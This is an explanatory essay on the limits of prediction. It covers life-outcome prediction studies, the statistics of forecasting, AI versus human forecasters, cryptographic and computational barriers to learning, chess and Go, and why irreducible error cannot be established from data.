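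Much of the error that counts as irreducible here is therefore irreducible only with these inputs. A longer questionnaire could have covered Lola's neighbour, and another interview at 14 might have recorded the death of Bella's father. But Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall. Each child seemed to need different questions. For example, one boy had a wealthy family as mentors, and another had a landlord who built him a gym in the basement.

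Adding questions also makes learning harder. With only 1,000 variables, a model with a term for each variable and each pair has 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the Challenge provided data on 2,121 children to learn from. Data on more families would reduce only the learning error. More variables would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error.

We can't determine from the interviews how much of the error each source accounts for. Forty specially chosen families are not a representative sample, and with hindsight people can find a reason for almost any grade. The researchers reduced this risk by keeping the child's actual and predicted GPA from the main interviewer, but the families knew how the child had done.

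### More outcomes, more people

The Challenge might have picked six unusually unpredictable outcomes. To check, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, 2026). For 31% of the outcomes, the model they selected did no better than predicting the average.

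| Outcome at age 15 | R² |
|---|---|
| Main caregiver is married to the child's other parent | 0.63 |
| Child's height | 0.62 |
| Household income | 0.53 |
| Median outcome about a parent only | 0.11 |
| Median of all 484 outcomes | 0.03 |
| Median outcome about the child only | 0.02 |

The most predictable outcomes tend to be stable or to change steadily. For height, a model that used only the child's sex and height for their age at 9 matched the best of thousands of models. Across all outcomes, the median advantage over a regression with a single variable was 0.01. Scales that combine several answers were somewhat more predictable than other outcomes (a median of 0.06 compared with 0.02), because averaging cancels some of the noise, as it does with July temperatures.

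Cantrell and colleagues tested only standard methods, on about 2,000 families. Newer methods use far larger datasets. In 2023, Savcisens and colleagues published life2vec, a transformer trained on entries in Danish national registers, such as jobs, diagnoses and changes of address. It learns from the order of the entries in a person's life as if they were words in a text. The researchers report that it predicted early death and other outcomes considerably better than earlier methods.

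A model can be this accurate and still predict little about any one person. Suppose 200 people in a group of 10,000 will die within four years, and a model correctly classifies 80% of those who will die and 80% of those who won't. It predicts death for 160 people who die and 1,960 who survive, so it is wrong about more than 92% of the people it expects to die.

Registers also contain only what governments need to record. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) describes PreFer, a contest to predict fertility in the Netherlands from survey and register data. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sivak and colleagues in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large register did, mainly because the survey had asked people about their plans to have children. Some of what looks like chance in a person's life is therefore information that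 registers lack but the person could provide.

### How many forecasts it takes

Researchers can compare thousands of families, but each election or war happens only once. Forecasters therefore give probabilities for many different questions. Their forecasts are often graded by the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

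Take an event with a true probability of 70%. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

and one who says 60% has an expected score of

0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22

The first forecaster is as good as anyone could be with the available information, but the expected advantage over the other is only 0.01 per question. Luck matters much more on any one question. The better forecaster gains 0.07 on the other if the event happens and loses 0.13 if it doesn't. This difference has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so it takes 336 such questions for the expected advantage to reach two standard errors. With 50 questions, the worse forecaster still gets the better score 22% of the time.

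In general, if the true probability is p and one forecaster is off by d, the number of questions needed is

n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

n rises to 1,344 for an error of 5 percentage points instead of 10, and to 8,400 for an error of 2 points. As forecasters approach the floor, it becomes harder to tell which of them is closer and whether any has reached it.

This makes some claims about AI forecasters hard to believe. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus, includes a study in which a language model scored 0.0934 and a human crowd 0.0952 on 177 questions (lower is better). Confirming a gap of 0.0018 would take well over a thousand questions like the one above. The researchers had also rescaled the model's probabilities, but not the crowd's. Without the rescaling, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Like several other studies that claim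 parity with the best humans, this one used questions whose answers were already known, and information about the answers can leak into what a model reads. The review gives more weight to live tournaments, where the answers aren't yet known.

### AI against professional forecasters

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think trained people are already close to the irreducible error in geopolitical forecasting. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly those working in teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, whose author usually disagrees with them, calls this a great test case. If AI levels off near the best human forecasters, there may be something special about the human level, but if it keeps improving, the same could happen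 with other skills.

The closest thing to a fair test is a tournament that Metaculus ran in early 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of leading AI bots answered the same 99 questions about coming events, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The score is roughly 100 times the difference between the teams' average log losses, in nats. The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), so the professionals won narrowly, possibly by chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03, so the gap in average log loss shrank from about 0.2 nats to about 0.01 within a year.

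Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and the best bot on its own scored −4.51 against the professional team. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, their margins tended to be larger.

Other results get more attention but are weaker evidence about the prediction. Astral Codex Ten reports that an AI came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone, and in September 2026 there were reports that an AI had won one of these Cups. The Cup has only 50 or 60 questions, so luck plays a large part. Partway through the summer Cup, only two of the ten best humans from the spring were in the top ten, and a bot from the company whose AI had come third was 40th. Most entrants are amateurs, and forecasters earn points for predicting early, which is easier for an AI because it doesn't need to sleep. AI also won a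 Metaculus contest about financial markets, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about geopolitics.

The prediction, as they worded it, has not been refuted. That would require AI to clearly beat a team of trained people with tools, and the best evidence so far shows a near tie, on questions ranging from elections to Tesla's car deliveries. But the near tie doesn't support their explanation either, because AI that was going to surpass people would first have to match them. Astral Codex Ten extrapolates from Metaculus data that the best AI systems could match professional forecasters around the start of 2027 and be well ahead by the middle of that year.

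### Are people close to the limit?

Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, points out that even if prediction has limits, humans may be far from them. His evidence comes from a large forecasting tournament whose best participants became known as superforecasters. They were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. Rounding the superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 5% made them less accurate, so even the fine distinctions contained information. Forecasters who shared information in teams also did better than individuals with comparable training.

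These results show that the errors of ordinary forecasters, and even of good ones working alone, are somewhat above the lowest achievable level. They don't show how much a good team could improve, and Narayanan and Kapoor mainly had teams in mind.

Forecasters can agree with each other without having reached the limit of predictability. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge also made similar predictions, but all of them were far from the actual outcomes.

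Practice is one reason to expect further progress. Sotala cites research on why some professions develop real expertise and others don't. Weather forecasters get quick, clear feedback on the same task every day, while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers, who are on the list of poor performers, often don't. An AI can make up for some of this by practising on past events. One company trained a model on 100,000 forecasting questions, which would take a person 27 years at ten a day. Practice on this scale might reveal regularities too faint to notice in a few hundred cases, but if events don't share such regularities, the extra practice will soon stop helping.

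### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This is strong evidence against the general idea that trained people are close to the limit of persuasion, but less direct evidence against the prediction itself. People usually lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and donors give up money but may be glad to have helped. A stricter test would be whether AI is better than a skilled con artist at getting people to do things they later regret, such as handing over their savings, but such an experiment would be hard to run ethically.

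### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike the weather, people can change their behaviour in response to a forecast. Suppose a traffic app announces that x% of drivers will take a bridge, and some drivers avoid the bridge if they expect it to be busy, so the share that actually takes it is 80 − x/2 per cent. If the app announces 80%, which would be right if drivers ignored the forecast, only 40% take the bridge. But if it announces 53.3%, then 53.3% take it. A forecaster who understands the reaction can allow for it, as long as the reaction changes smoothly with the forecast.

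Sometimes no published forecast can be right. Suppose a government will tighten security if the published probability of an attack is 50% or more. With tighter security the risk is 10%, and without it 70%. If an analyst publishes 70%, the government acts and the risk falls to 10%. If the analyst publishes 10%, the government does nothing and the risk stays at 70%. Any other number would also be wrong, however intelligent the analyst is. The analyst can instead publish two forecasts, 70% without the measures and 10% with them. Both can be correct, and they are more useful to the government than a single number. But only one of them can be tested, because the government either acts or doesn't.

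Forecasters may also have to predict each other. In *Physical limits of inference* (2008), David Wolpert showed that two devices can't both predict each other perfectly. Suppose each device answers any yes-or-no question by turning its lamp on for yes or leaving it off for no. Someone asks the first device whether the second's lamp will be on, and asks the second whether the first's lamp will be off. The lamps match if the first device is correct and differ if the second is correct, so at least one device must be wrong.

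The argument assumes only that people can choose the two questions independently. It holds however fast the devices are, however much they know, and whether or not the world is deterministic. It allows one device to predict the other perfectly, and both to be right about most other things. But it implies that two companies or armies with equally good AI cannot each always know what the other will do. Either side can also make itself less predictable by choosing at random, like the goalkeeper facing a penalty.

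### What a small edge is worth

The forecaster who said 70% needed 336 questions to show an advantage over the one who said 60%. In a market, the same advantage can be worth a fortune. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and a trader knows that the true probability is 70%. Her capital grows fastest in the long run if she stakes a quarter of it each time. It then rises by 16.7% when the event happens and falls by 25% when it doesn't, so its average logarithmic growth per bet is

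0.7 × ln 1.167 + 0.3 × ln 0.75 ≈ 0.022

This is also the excess log loss, in nats, of a forecaster who says 60%. At about 2.2% per bet, the trader's capital would typically grow about 1,400-fold over 336 bets in a row.

The founder of a forecasting company told the blog Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and people with less successful bots are less likely to talk about them. But such a return wouldn't require extraordinary foresight, since about 500 successive bets with the trader's edge would be enough. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person might need several hours to find and analyse each opportunity.

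The founder would make more than $100 billion if he repeated the feat, but he doesn't expect to. He said his AI had already taken most of the easy money and that other people with similar systems were competing for the rest. Each bet on an underpriced contract pushes its price up towards the true probability, so the profit from good forecasts shrinks as more traders make them, even if the forecasts keep improving.

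A predictive advantage lasts longer where nobody is competing for it. Suppose a city has 1,000 families with the eviction risks described earlier and can help 100 of them. If it chooses at random, it will reach five or six of the families who would otherwise lose their homes. If it uses a predictor with an R² of 0.04 to choose the 100 families with the highest predicted risk, it will reach about 20.

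## Can there be patterns that no feasible computer could find?

People who forecast elections or the weather lack some of the information that determines the outcome. A learner can also fail when it has all the necessary information, if finding the pattern would take too much computing. In such cases, the data are compressible because a short program can produce them, but no feasible learner can discover that program.

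### Short rules that look like chance

Ciphers are the clearest example. Suppose someone encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key of 128 random bits. The cipher and the key fit into a short program, so the output has a low Kolmogorov complexity however long it gets, and Solomonoff's ideal predictor would soon predict it almost perfectly. A real learner without the key could not feasibly try every possible key, because there are 2^128 of them, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a machine that tested 10^18 keys a second would take about ten trillion years. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that JAX, a programming library for machine learning, generates its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on.

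Cryptographers call such output pseudorandom if no test that runs in polynomial time can tell it from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. (In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.) Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to requiring that no polynomial-time predictor can guess the next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time. The definition covers even tests that nobody has thought of. For example, if a sorting program that makes random choices ran measurably slower with this output than with coin flips, timing the program would be a test, and the output would not be pseudorandom.

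### Simple rules that are hard to learn

In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used cryptography to show that some simple kinds of rule are hard to learn. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a private key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore make unlimited training examples by encrypting known bits, with each encrypted message as an input and the original bit as its label. The rule that connects them is the decryption procedure, which is short and fast for anyone with the private key. A learner that could use these examples to predict the bits in new messages even slightly better than guessing would break the cipher.

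Kearns and Valiant proved that quite simple devices, such as logical formulas and neural networks with only a few layers, can express such rules. If the ciphers are secure, no efficient method can learn every rule that these devices can express, though many individual rules may still be easy to learn.

Noisy parity is an even simpler example. A lamp is connected to some of 1,000 switches, and it should light up when an odd number of the connected switches are on. 10% of the time, a fault makes it do the opposite. Someone who knows which switches are connected can predict the lamp with an average log loss of 0.47 bits, the same as for the biased coin.

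Without the fault, a computer could use linear algebra to find the connected switches from just over 1,000 random examples in less than a second. With it, about 2,000 examples still contain enough information, but nobody knows a feasible way to extract it. A learner could pick 1,000 examples, hope the fault affected none of them, and solve for the switches, but this would work only about once in 6 × 10^45 attempts. Faster methods exist, but they also take far too long. Until a learner finds the connected switches, its loss stays at 1 bit per example, and the 0.53 bits of excess loss are indistinguishable from chance.

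Learners that improve by small corrections have nothing to guide them here, because a guess that is wrong about even one switch predicts the lamp no better than a coin flip. The rule leaves no traces in simple statistics, so it lacks what Poggio calls genericity.

### What the hardness results assume

Nobody has proved that these ciphers are secure. Pseudorandom generators exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two 300-digit primes takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could factor the product, so newer ciphers rely on other problems, including relatives of noisy parity. One-way functions can't exist if P equals NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. Most experts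 think P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

Experts can be wrong about which problems are hard. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition specifies a value for each of three variables and requires at least one of them to match. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables.

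The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that hundreds of studies rely on the hypothesis, and that the two computer scientists who proposed it and a prominent sceptic are helping to organise an independent review. A month after the announcements, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The claims do not settle whether P equals NP, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026), and they do not directly break existing encryption, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be too slow to be useful. Methods that take 2^√n and 2^(n/log₂ n) steps are both faster than exponential, but for 1,000 variables the first needs about three billion steps and the second about 10^30. A method of roughly the slower kind has been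 known for noisy parity since 2003.

AI companies have also claimed proofs that certain computations can't be made faster. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs in November 2026 that some easily defined quantities have no efficient formula. OpenAI also claimed that the number of steps in the fastest possible method for multiplying large n-by-n matrices grows as n^2.25. If this is correct, no intelligence could find a method with a lower exponent in the same model of arithmetic. Computers can check formal versions of the main results, but Root.cz knew of no full public review by human experts of the proof about formulas.

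### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure a learner with limited computing can find in data. Among all probability models that run within a given time limit, they choose the one that minimises

length of the model's program + expected log loss on the data

The program's length in bits is the epiplexity of the data, and the expected loss is the data's time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this learner. If a good pseudorandom generator stretches a 128-bit key into a million bits, the output has an ordinary entropy of 128 bits. For any polynomial-time learner, though, its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to zero. For a million bits that alternate between 0 and 1, both quantities are close to zero.

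The team tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that all change at once. One of 256 possible rules determines each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour, so after 48 steps it has the original colour of the cell 48 places to its left. Under rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both white, and otherwise takes the opposite of the left neighbour's colour.

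Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. The networks soon mastered rule 15, which required them to learn very little. They made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the team used more computing power, and the networks learned a lot of structure.

A transformer learned to predict eight steps of rule 30 as well as possible, but when researchers reversed the task and asked for the starting row, its loss stayed above the minimum. In another test, they ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid h of the starting cells from the network. The loss eventually fell to its minimum of h bits, but the computing this took grew exponentially with h. The network seemed to be checking all 2^h possible settings of the hidden cells. With less computing, the researchers could have mistaken the remaining excess loss for irreducible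 error. Estimates of irreducible loss from fitted scaling laws could be too high for the same reason, since real text contains strings such as passwords and encrypted data.

Data that is harder to predict can also teach a network more. When chess records listed the moves before the final position, a network could work out the position simply by applying the moves in order. When the position came first, the network had to infer which moves might have led to it. This order produced a higher loss but also a higher measured epiplexity. After further training, the network that saw the position first was as good as the other at chess puzzles and much better at judging which side was ahead. In a comparison of data types, web text had the most epiplexity, chess had less, and small images had the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail.

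These numbers are estimates that depend on the networks and training methods used. A quick method, based on how far the loss falls during training, typically gives values several times larger than a more rigorous method does, but the two usually rank datasets similarly. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data, which is much slower than the growth they estimate for natural data.

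### Processes without a shortcut

Rule 30 is also a standard example of computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's term for processes whose outcome nobody can work out faster than by running them step by step. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell develops as follows:

1
111
11001
1101111
110010001

Rule 30's pattern stays regular at the left edge but looks random in the middle. Under rule 15, anyone can write down the millionth row directly from the first, but for rule 30 the obvious method is to calculate every row in between. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that nature is full of such processes and that AI will therefore never solve all of science. He relies on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, a conjecture that a predictor's computations are at most as sophisticated as those of the system it predicts.

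To illustrate the problem, Wolfram trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton and asked it to continue patterns it had not seen. It got the simple parts right but the complicated parts only roughly right, and small errors grew as the pattern continued. This is weak evidence about what larger networks could do, because Wolfram's had only 800,000 parameters. He also notes that the network's loss sometimes dropped suddenly during training, and that more drops were possible.

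Irreducibility is a much weaker barrier than a cipher. Calculating the first thousand rows of rule 30 takes about a million cell updates, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. If a physical system followed rule 30 at one step per second, the laptop could predict it an hour ahead almost instantly. Irreducibility seriously hinders prediction only when the system does more computing than any available computer, as the 10^22 molecules in a litre of air do.

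Even then, a predictor may not need all the details. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that some irreducible automata have coarse descriptions that are easy to predict. Rule 146, which produces chaotic patterns, is an example. A cell becomes black if it and both neighbours are black, or if exactly one of the three is black and that one is a neighbour. Otherwise it becomes white. We can divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block full if all its cells are black. A block will be full three steps later exactly when it and the blocks on either side are full now. So a block is full after 300 steps only if it was in the middle of 201 full blocks at the start, which a predictor can check without simulating the steps in between.

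Israeli and Goldenfeld found such descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110, which can carry out any computation, but not for rule 30. But a predictable description may leave out what people want to know. In a random row under rule 146, only one block in 512 is full after three steps, and soon practically none are. The coarse law predicts this correctly but reveals almost nothing about the pattern of black and white cells.

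Wolfram agrees that irreducible systems contain infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, and he thinks AI can help find them. The disagreement is about how many important questions fall within those pockets. Finzi and colleagues observed a network finding such pockets in rule 54. With a limited computing budget, the network appeared to learn a growing collection of moving shapes and how they collide. Once the budget was large enough, a network that simulated every step suddenly performed better. It also needed much less structure, because it could apply the short rule directly.

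### How much computing physics allows

The physical limits listed by Genewein and colleagues are far beyond present technology. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules per arithmetic operation. Even if each operation had to erase 10,000 bits, the chip would be using more than 20,000 times the minimum energy. Bremermann's limit allows a kilogram of matter about 10^50 elementary steps per second, while the chip does about 10^15 operations per second. Bekenstein's bound allows a kilogram within a radius of 10 centimetres to hold about 3 × 10^42 bits, roughly 10^28 times as many as a large hard drive. At Landauer's minimum, erasing one bit for each possible 128-bit key would take only about as much energy as humanity uses in 14 hours, so physics alone does not rule out trying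 them all. For a 256-bit key, it would take nearly three trillion times the energy that the sun will emit in its lifetime. A quantum computer could reduce the number of steps to about its square root, but a 256-bit key would still require about 2^128 steps.

### Chess and Go

Chess and Go have fully known rules, no chance and no hidden information, so the only obstacle to perfect play is computation. Chess has about 5 × 10^44 possible positions and Go about 2 × 10^170. At 10^18 positions a second, checking every chess position would take about a billion times the age of the universe. Genewein and colleagues conclude that even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess. An engine might still play perfectly from the starting position without anyone being able to prove it.

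Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and the results of strong players fit this. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days to consult engines, nearly every game ends in a draw. Organisers of engine championships therefore use openings that favour one side, and have each engine play both sides of each opening.

Draws also put a ceiling on Elo ratings, which could otherwise rise forever. Suppose an engine drew 98% of its games against a perfect player and lost the other 2%. It would score 49%, so the perfect player would be only about 7 Elo points ahead. When games start from unbalanced openings, the gaps between engines are larger, and new versions of Stockfish, the leading engine, have continued to beat older ones. An engine can therefore be close to the ceiling in balanced games and still have room to improve in difficult positions.

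Draws between engines also don't prove that the engines play perfectly, because similar engines may share blind spots. Researchers have worked out perfect play for all chess positions with up to seven pieces, and in one of them the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate. Winning such a position tests an engine in ways that an ordinary game rarely does.

In Go, White receives points for moving second, usually including a half point that prevents draws. KataGo, a leading Go program, estimates that 7 points would be fair under Chinese rules, so with that value perfect play would presumably end in a draw. But KataGo is far from perfect. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for its weaknesses. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, even though it lost easily to human amateurs. A strong amateur later used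 its strategy to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program. Years of self-play had left a serious weakness that ordinary opponents did not exploit.

### When an approximation is enough

The technologist Ramez Naam has used the difficulty of such problems to argue against an intelligence explosion. If the computing needed doubles with every extra part of a problem, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more parts. Naam suggests that designing intelligence might be this hard, in which case each improvement would lead to a smaller one.

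Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that hardness results usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, which people rarely need. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of places is a hard problem, but delivery companies can use a route that is nearly the shortest. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. Gwern adds that people can change a problem to make it easier, for instance by painting lines on a warehouse floor for robots to follow. One of Naam's own examples, protein folding, supports Gwern. Some versions of it are extremely hard in theory, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the structures of many natural proteins accurately.

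A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Complexity no bar to AI* objects that computational complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it measures how hard it is to approximate the answer in an average case. By that standard, finding good delivery routes is easy, but breaking ciphers and learning noisy parity are still hard. An approximate key doesn't help break a cipher, because a key with 127 of its 128 bits correct still decrypts the message into gibberish.

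Some problems seem to be easy to approximate only up to a point. In 3-SAT, setting the variables at random satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average, because a condition fails only if all three of its variables have the wrong value. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee satisfying noticeably more than seven-eighths of the conditions, even when all of them can be satisfied. But this is also a worst-case result, and Gwern notes that programs routinely solve practical problems of this kind with millions of variables.

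Genewein and colleagues similarly conclude that a proof that an exact solution is out of reach may have little bearing on what a superintelligence can do in practice. Few theorems identify problems that are hard even to approximate. The quality of the best approximation may also be impossible to know in advance. For example, no general method can calculate how closely programs of each length can reproduce a given string of data, and the only way to find out is to run the programs.

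For some problems, though, people can measure how close they are to the best answer. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. According to Eurasia Review, researchers had proved by June that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was within 0.01% of the best possible. In May 2004, after a computation that would have taken a single machine about 85 years, they proved that his route was the shortest. Nobody has a comparable lower bound on the error of a language model.

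## Why can experiment and observation not settle the question?

Researchers could prove that Helsgaun's route was the shortest because they knew the position of every place and exactly what counted as a route. To prove that nobody could lower a predictor's error, they would have to show that the predictor has missed no pattern, using only a finite record of past events.

### Patterns that nobody can rule out

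A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and no program can calculate this for every string. Such a program could check a list of a predictor's errors for missed patterns. If no program that prints the list were shorter than the list itself, the errors would contain no regularity worth knowing. The proof that this calculation is impossible in general grew out of a puzzle that Bertrand Russell credited to G. G. Berry. The phrase "the smallest whole number that takes at least a billion words to specify" contradicts itself, because it specifies that number in 13 words.

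With programs in place of words, the puzzle becomes a proof:

1. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could calculate the complexity of any string.
2. Write a second program that goes through all strings in order of length, runs the first program on each, and prints the first string with a complexity of at least a million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are only finitely many shorter programs.
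3. The second program contains the first (10,000 bits), the number one million (about 20 bits) and some instructions (say 1,000 bits). It is therefore about 11,000 bits long.
4. It prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

Making the first program longer does not help, because the second can use a larger number, and writing down a number N takes only about log₂ N bits.

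In a 1993 lecture, *The Berry Paradox*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin explains how he extended this argument from calculation to proof. His program goes through all possible proofs in a formal system, in order of length, until it finds one showing that a particular number needs a program of at least N bits, and then prints that number. The program is only log₂ N + c bits long, where c is roughly the length of the system's proof checker. For large N this is far less than N, so if the system proves only true statements, it contains no such proof.

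*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives an example with ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. If the complexity of ZFC were 5,000 bits, nearly all 6,000-bit strings would have a complexity above 5,000 bits, but ZFC could not prove this for any of them. In *Surprises in Logic* (2016), the mathematician John Baez calls this barrier "surprisingly low".

Proving that a string is simple is much easier, since one short program that outputs it is enough. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* that even gzip, an ordinary compression program, gives upper limits on complexity, which have helped researchers measure how similar two DNA sequences are. But a file that gzip can't shorten may still have a short description. One example is an encrypted list of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on.

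Whether Chaitin's theorem limits science depends on what counts as a scientific description. Chaitin (2002), in *On the intelligibility of the universe*, argues that to understand data is to compress it, and treats a theory as a program that calculates observations. If he is right, nobody can prove that a large and complicated body of data has no simpler theory. The Bactra Review's *The Computational Beauty of Nature* objects that this allows too few kinds of description. The law "90% heads" describes a biased coin well, although it does not reproduce any particular sequence of tosses.

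### Samples cannot guarantee randomness

Without assumptions about the source, samples also cannot guarantee the weaker, statistical claim that the source's entropy is as high as the predictor's loss. Suppose a machine prints a million cards, each with 1,000 zeros and ones. If it tosses a fair coin for every symbol, each card has an entropy of 1,000 bits. But a second machine might have a secret list of 10^14 cards, which someone made by tossing coins, and print a randomly chosen card from the list each time. Anyone who knew the list could predict each card with a loss of only about 47 bits. The second machine has about a 0.5% chance of printing the same card twice among the million, and unless it does, no test can distinguish it from the first.

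*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a general version of this. A method that must work for every possible source can't use N samples to guarantee a lower limit on entropy above about 2 ln N nats plus a small constant. For a million samples, that is about 47 bits. To guarantee 1,000 bits, the method would need roughly 2^500 samples. An upper limit is again easy to get, because any predictor's average log loss on new samples provides one.

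The same restriction applies to mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The first half of a book may share hundreds of bits with the second half, but we could not guarantee this from any finite sample of books without further assumptions. McAllester and Stratos recommend training predictors to estimate the two entropies whose difference is the mutual information. This worked well in their experiments, but the resulting estimate is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound.

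Assumptions can restore the guarantee. If engineers open the machine and find a device that tosses coins, they have good reason to believe the figure of 1,000 bits. Their confidence then comes from knowing how the machine works, which they could not have learned from the cards alone.

### Four explanations for the same error

In practice, researchers have a predictor with some remaining error and want to know why it remains. The error may come from chance, missing inputs, too few data or a weak model, and a single score is compatible with any mixture of the four. Researchers can test each explanation, but a negative result usually leaves a way out:

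| Possible source | Test | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | Add an input | A different input might help |
| Too few data | Add data | The improvement may be too slow to notice, or come later |
| Weak model | Try another model | A better one may not exist yet |
| Chance | Repeat identical cases | The repeats may differ in some way that nobody recorded |

Repeating identical cases is the only one of these tests that measures the irreducible error directly. Suppose neuroscientists show a volunteer 1,000 pictures twice each and record how strongly one brain region responds. If the correlation between the first and second responses is 0.6, the picture accounts for 60% of the variance of a single response. No model that receives only the picture can then achieve an R² above 0.6. This limit, set by the noise in the data, is called the noise ceiling.

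The ceiling makes other scores easier to interpret. A model with an R² of 0.3 is only halfway to the best possible result, so more data or a better design should help, while a model with 0.58 has almost nothing left to learn from the pictures. Eye-tracking data might still explain some of the remaining variance, because only the picture was identical across the two showings.

Noise ceilings can also be wrong. If both showings of a picture always came within a minute of each other, the volunteer would be about equally tired for both. The two responses would be more alike for a reason unrelated to the picture, and the ceiling would be too high.

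For many of the most interesting predictions, nobody can repeat the case. Historians cannot restart Europe in July 1914 a hundred times and count how often a world war follows. Families who gave the same answers in the Fragile Families study still differed in ways that only interviews revealed, so they were not repeats of the same case. Meteorologists can rerun a weather model from the same starting state, but this shows only how the model behaves, because they cannot rerun the atmosphere.

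### Curves that separate too late

If researchers can't measure the lowest possible error directly, they can try to extrapolate to it, as they do with scaling laws. But curves with different limits can look the same over the range that anyone has measured. In this example, x is the computing used, as a multiple of the smallest run:

| x | 1 + x^−0.30 | 0.95 + 1.05x^−0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
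| 10 | 1.501 | 1.514 |
| 100 | 1.251 | 1.253 |
| 1,000 | 1.126 | 1.113 |
| 1 million | 1.016 | 0.975 |
| Limit | 1.000 | 0.950 |

Between x = 1 and x = 1,000, the two curves differ by less than 0.015. If measured losses vary by 0.01 or 0.02 from run to run, it will be hard to tell the curves apart with a few dozen runs. The second curve doesn't fall below the first curve's limit until about x = 79,000, so directly refuting that limit would take about 79 times as much computing as the largest run.

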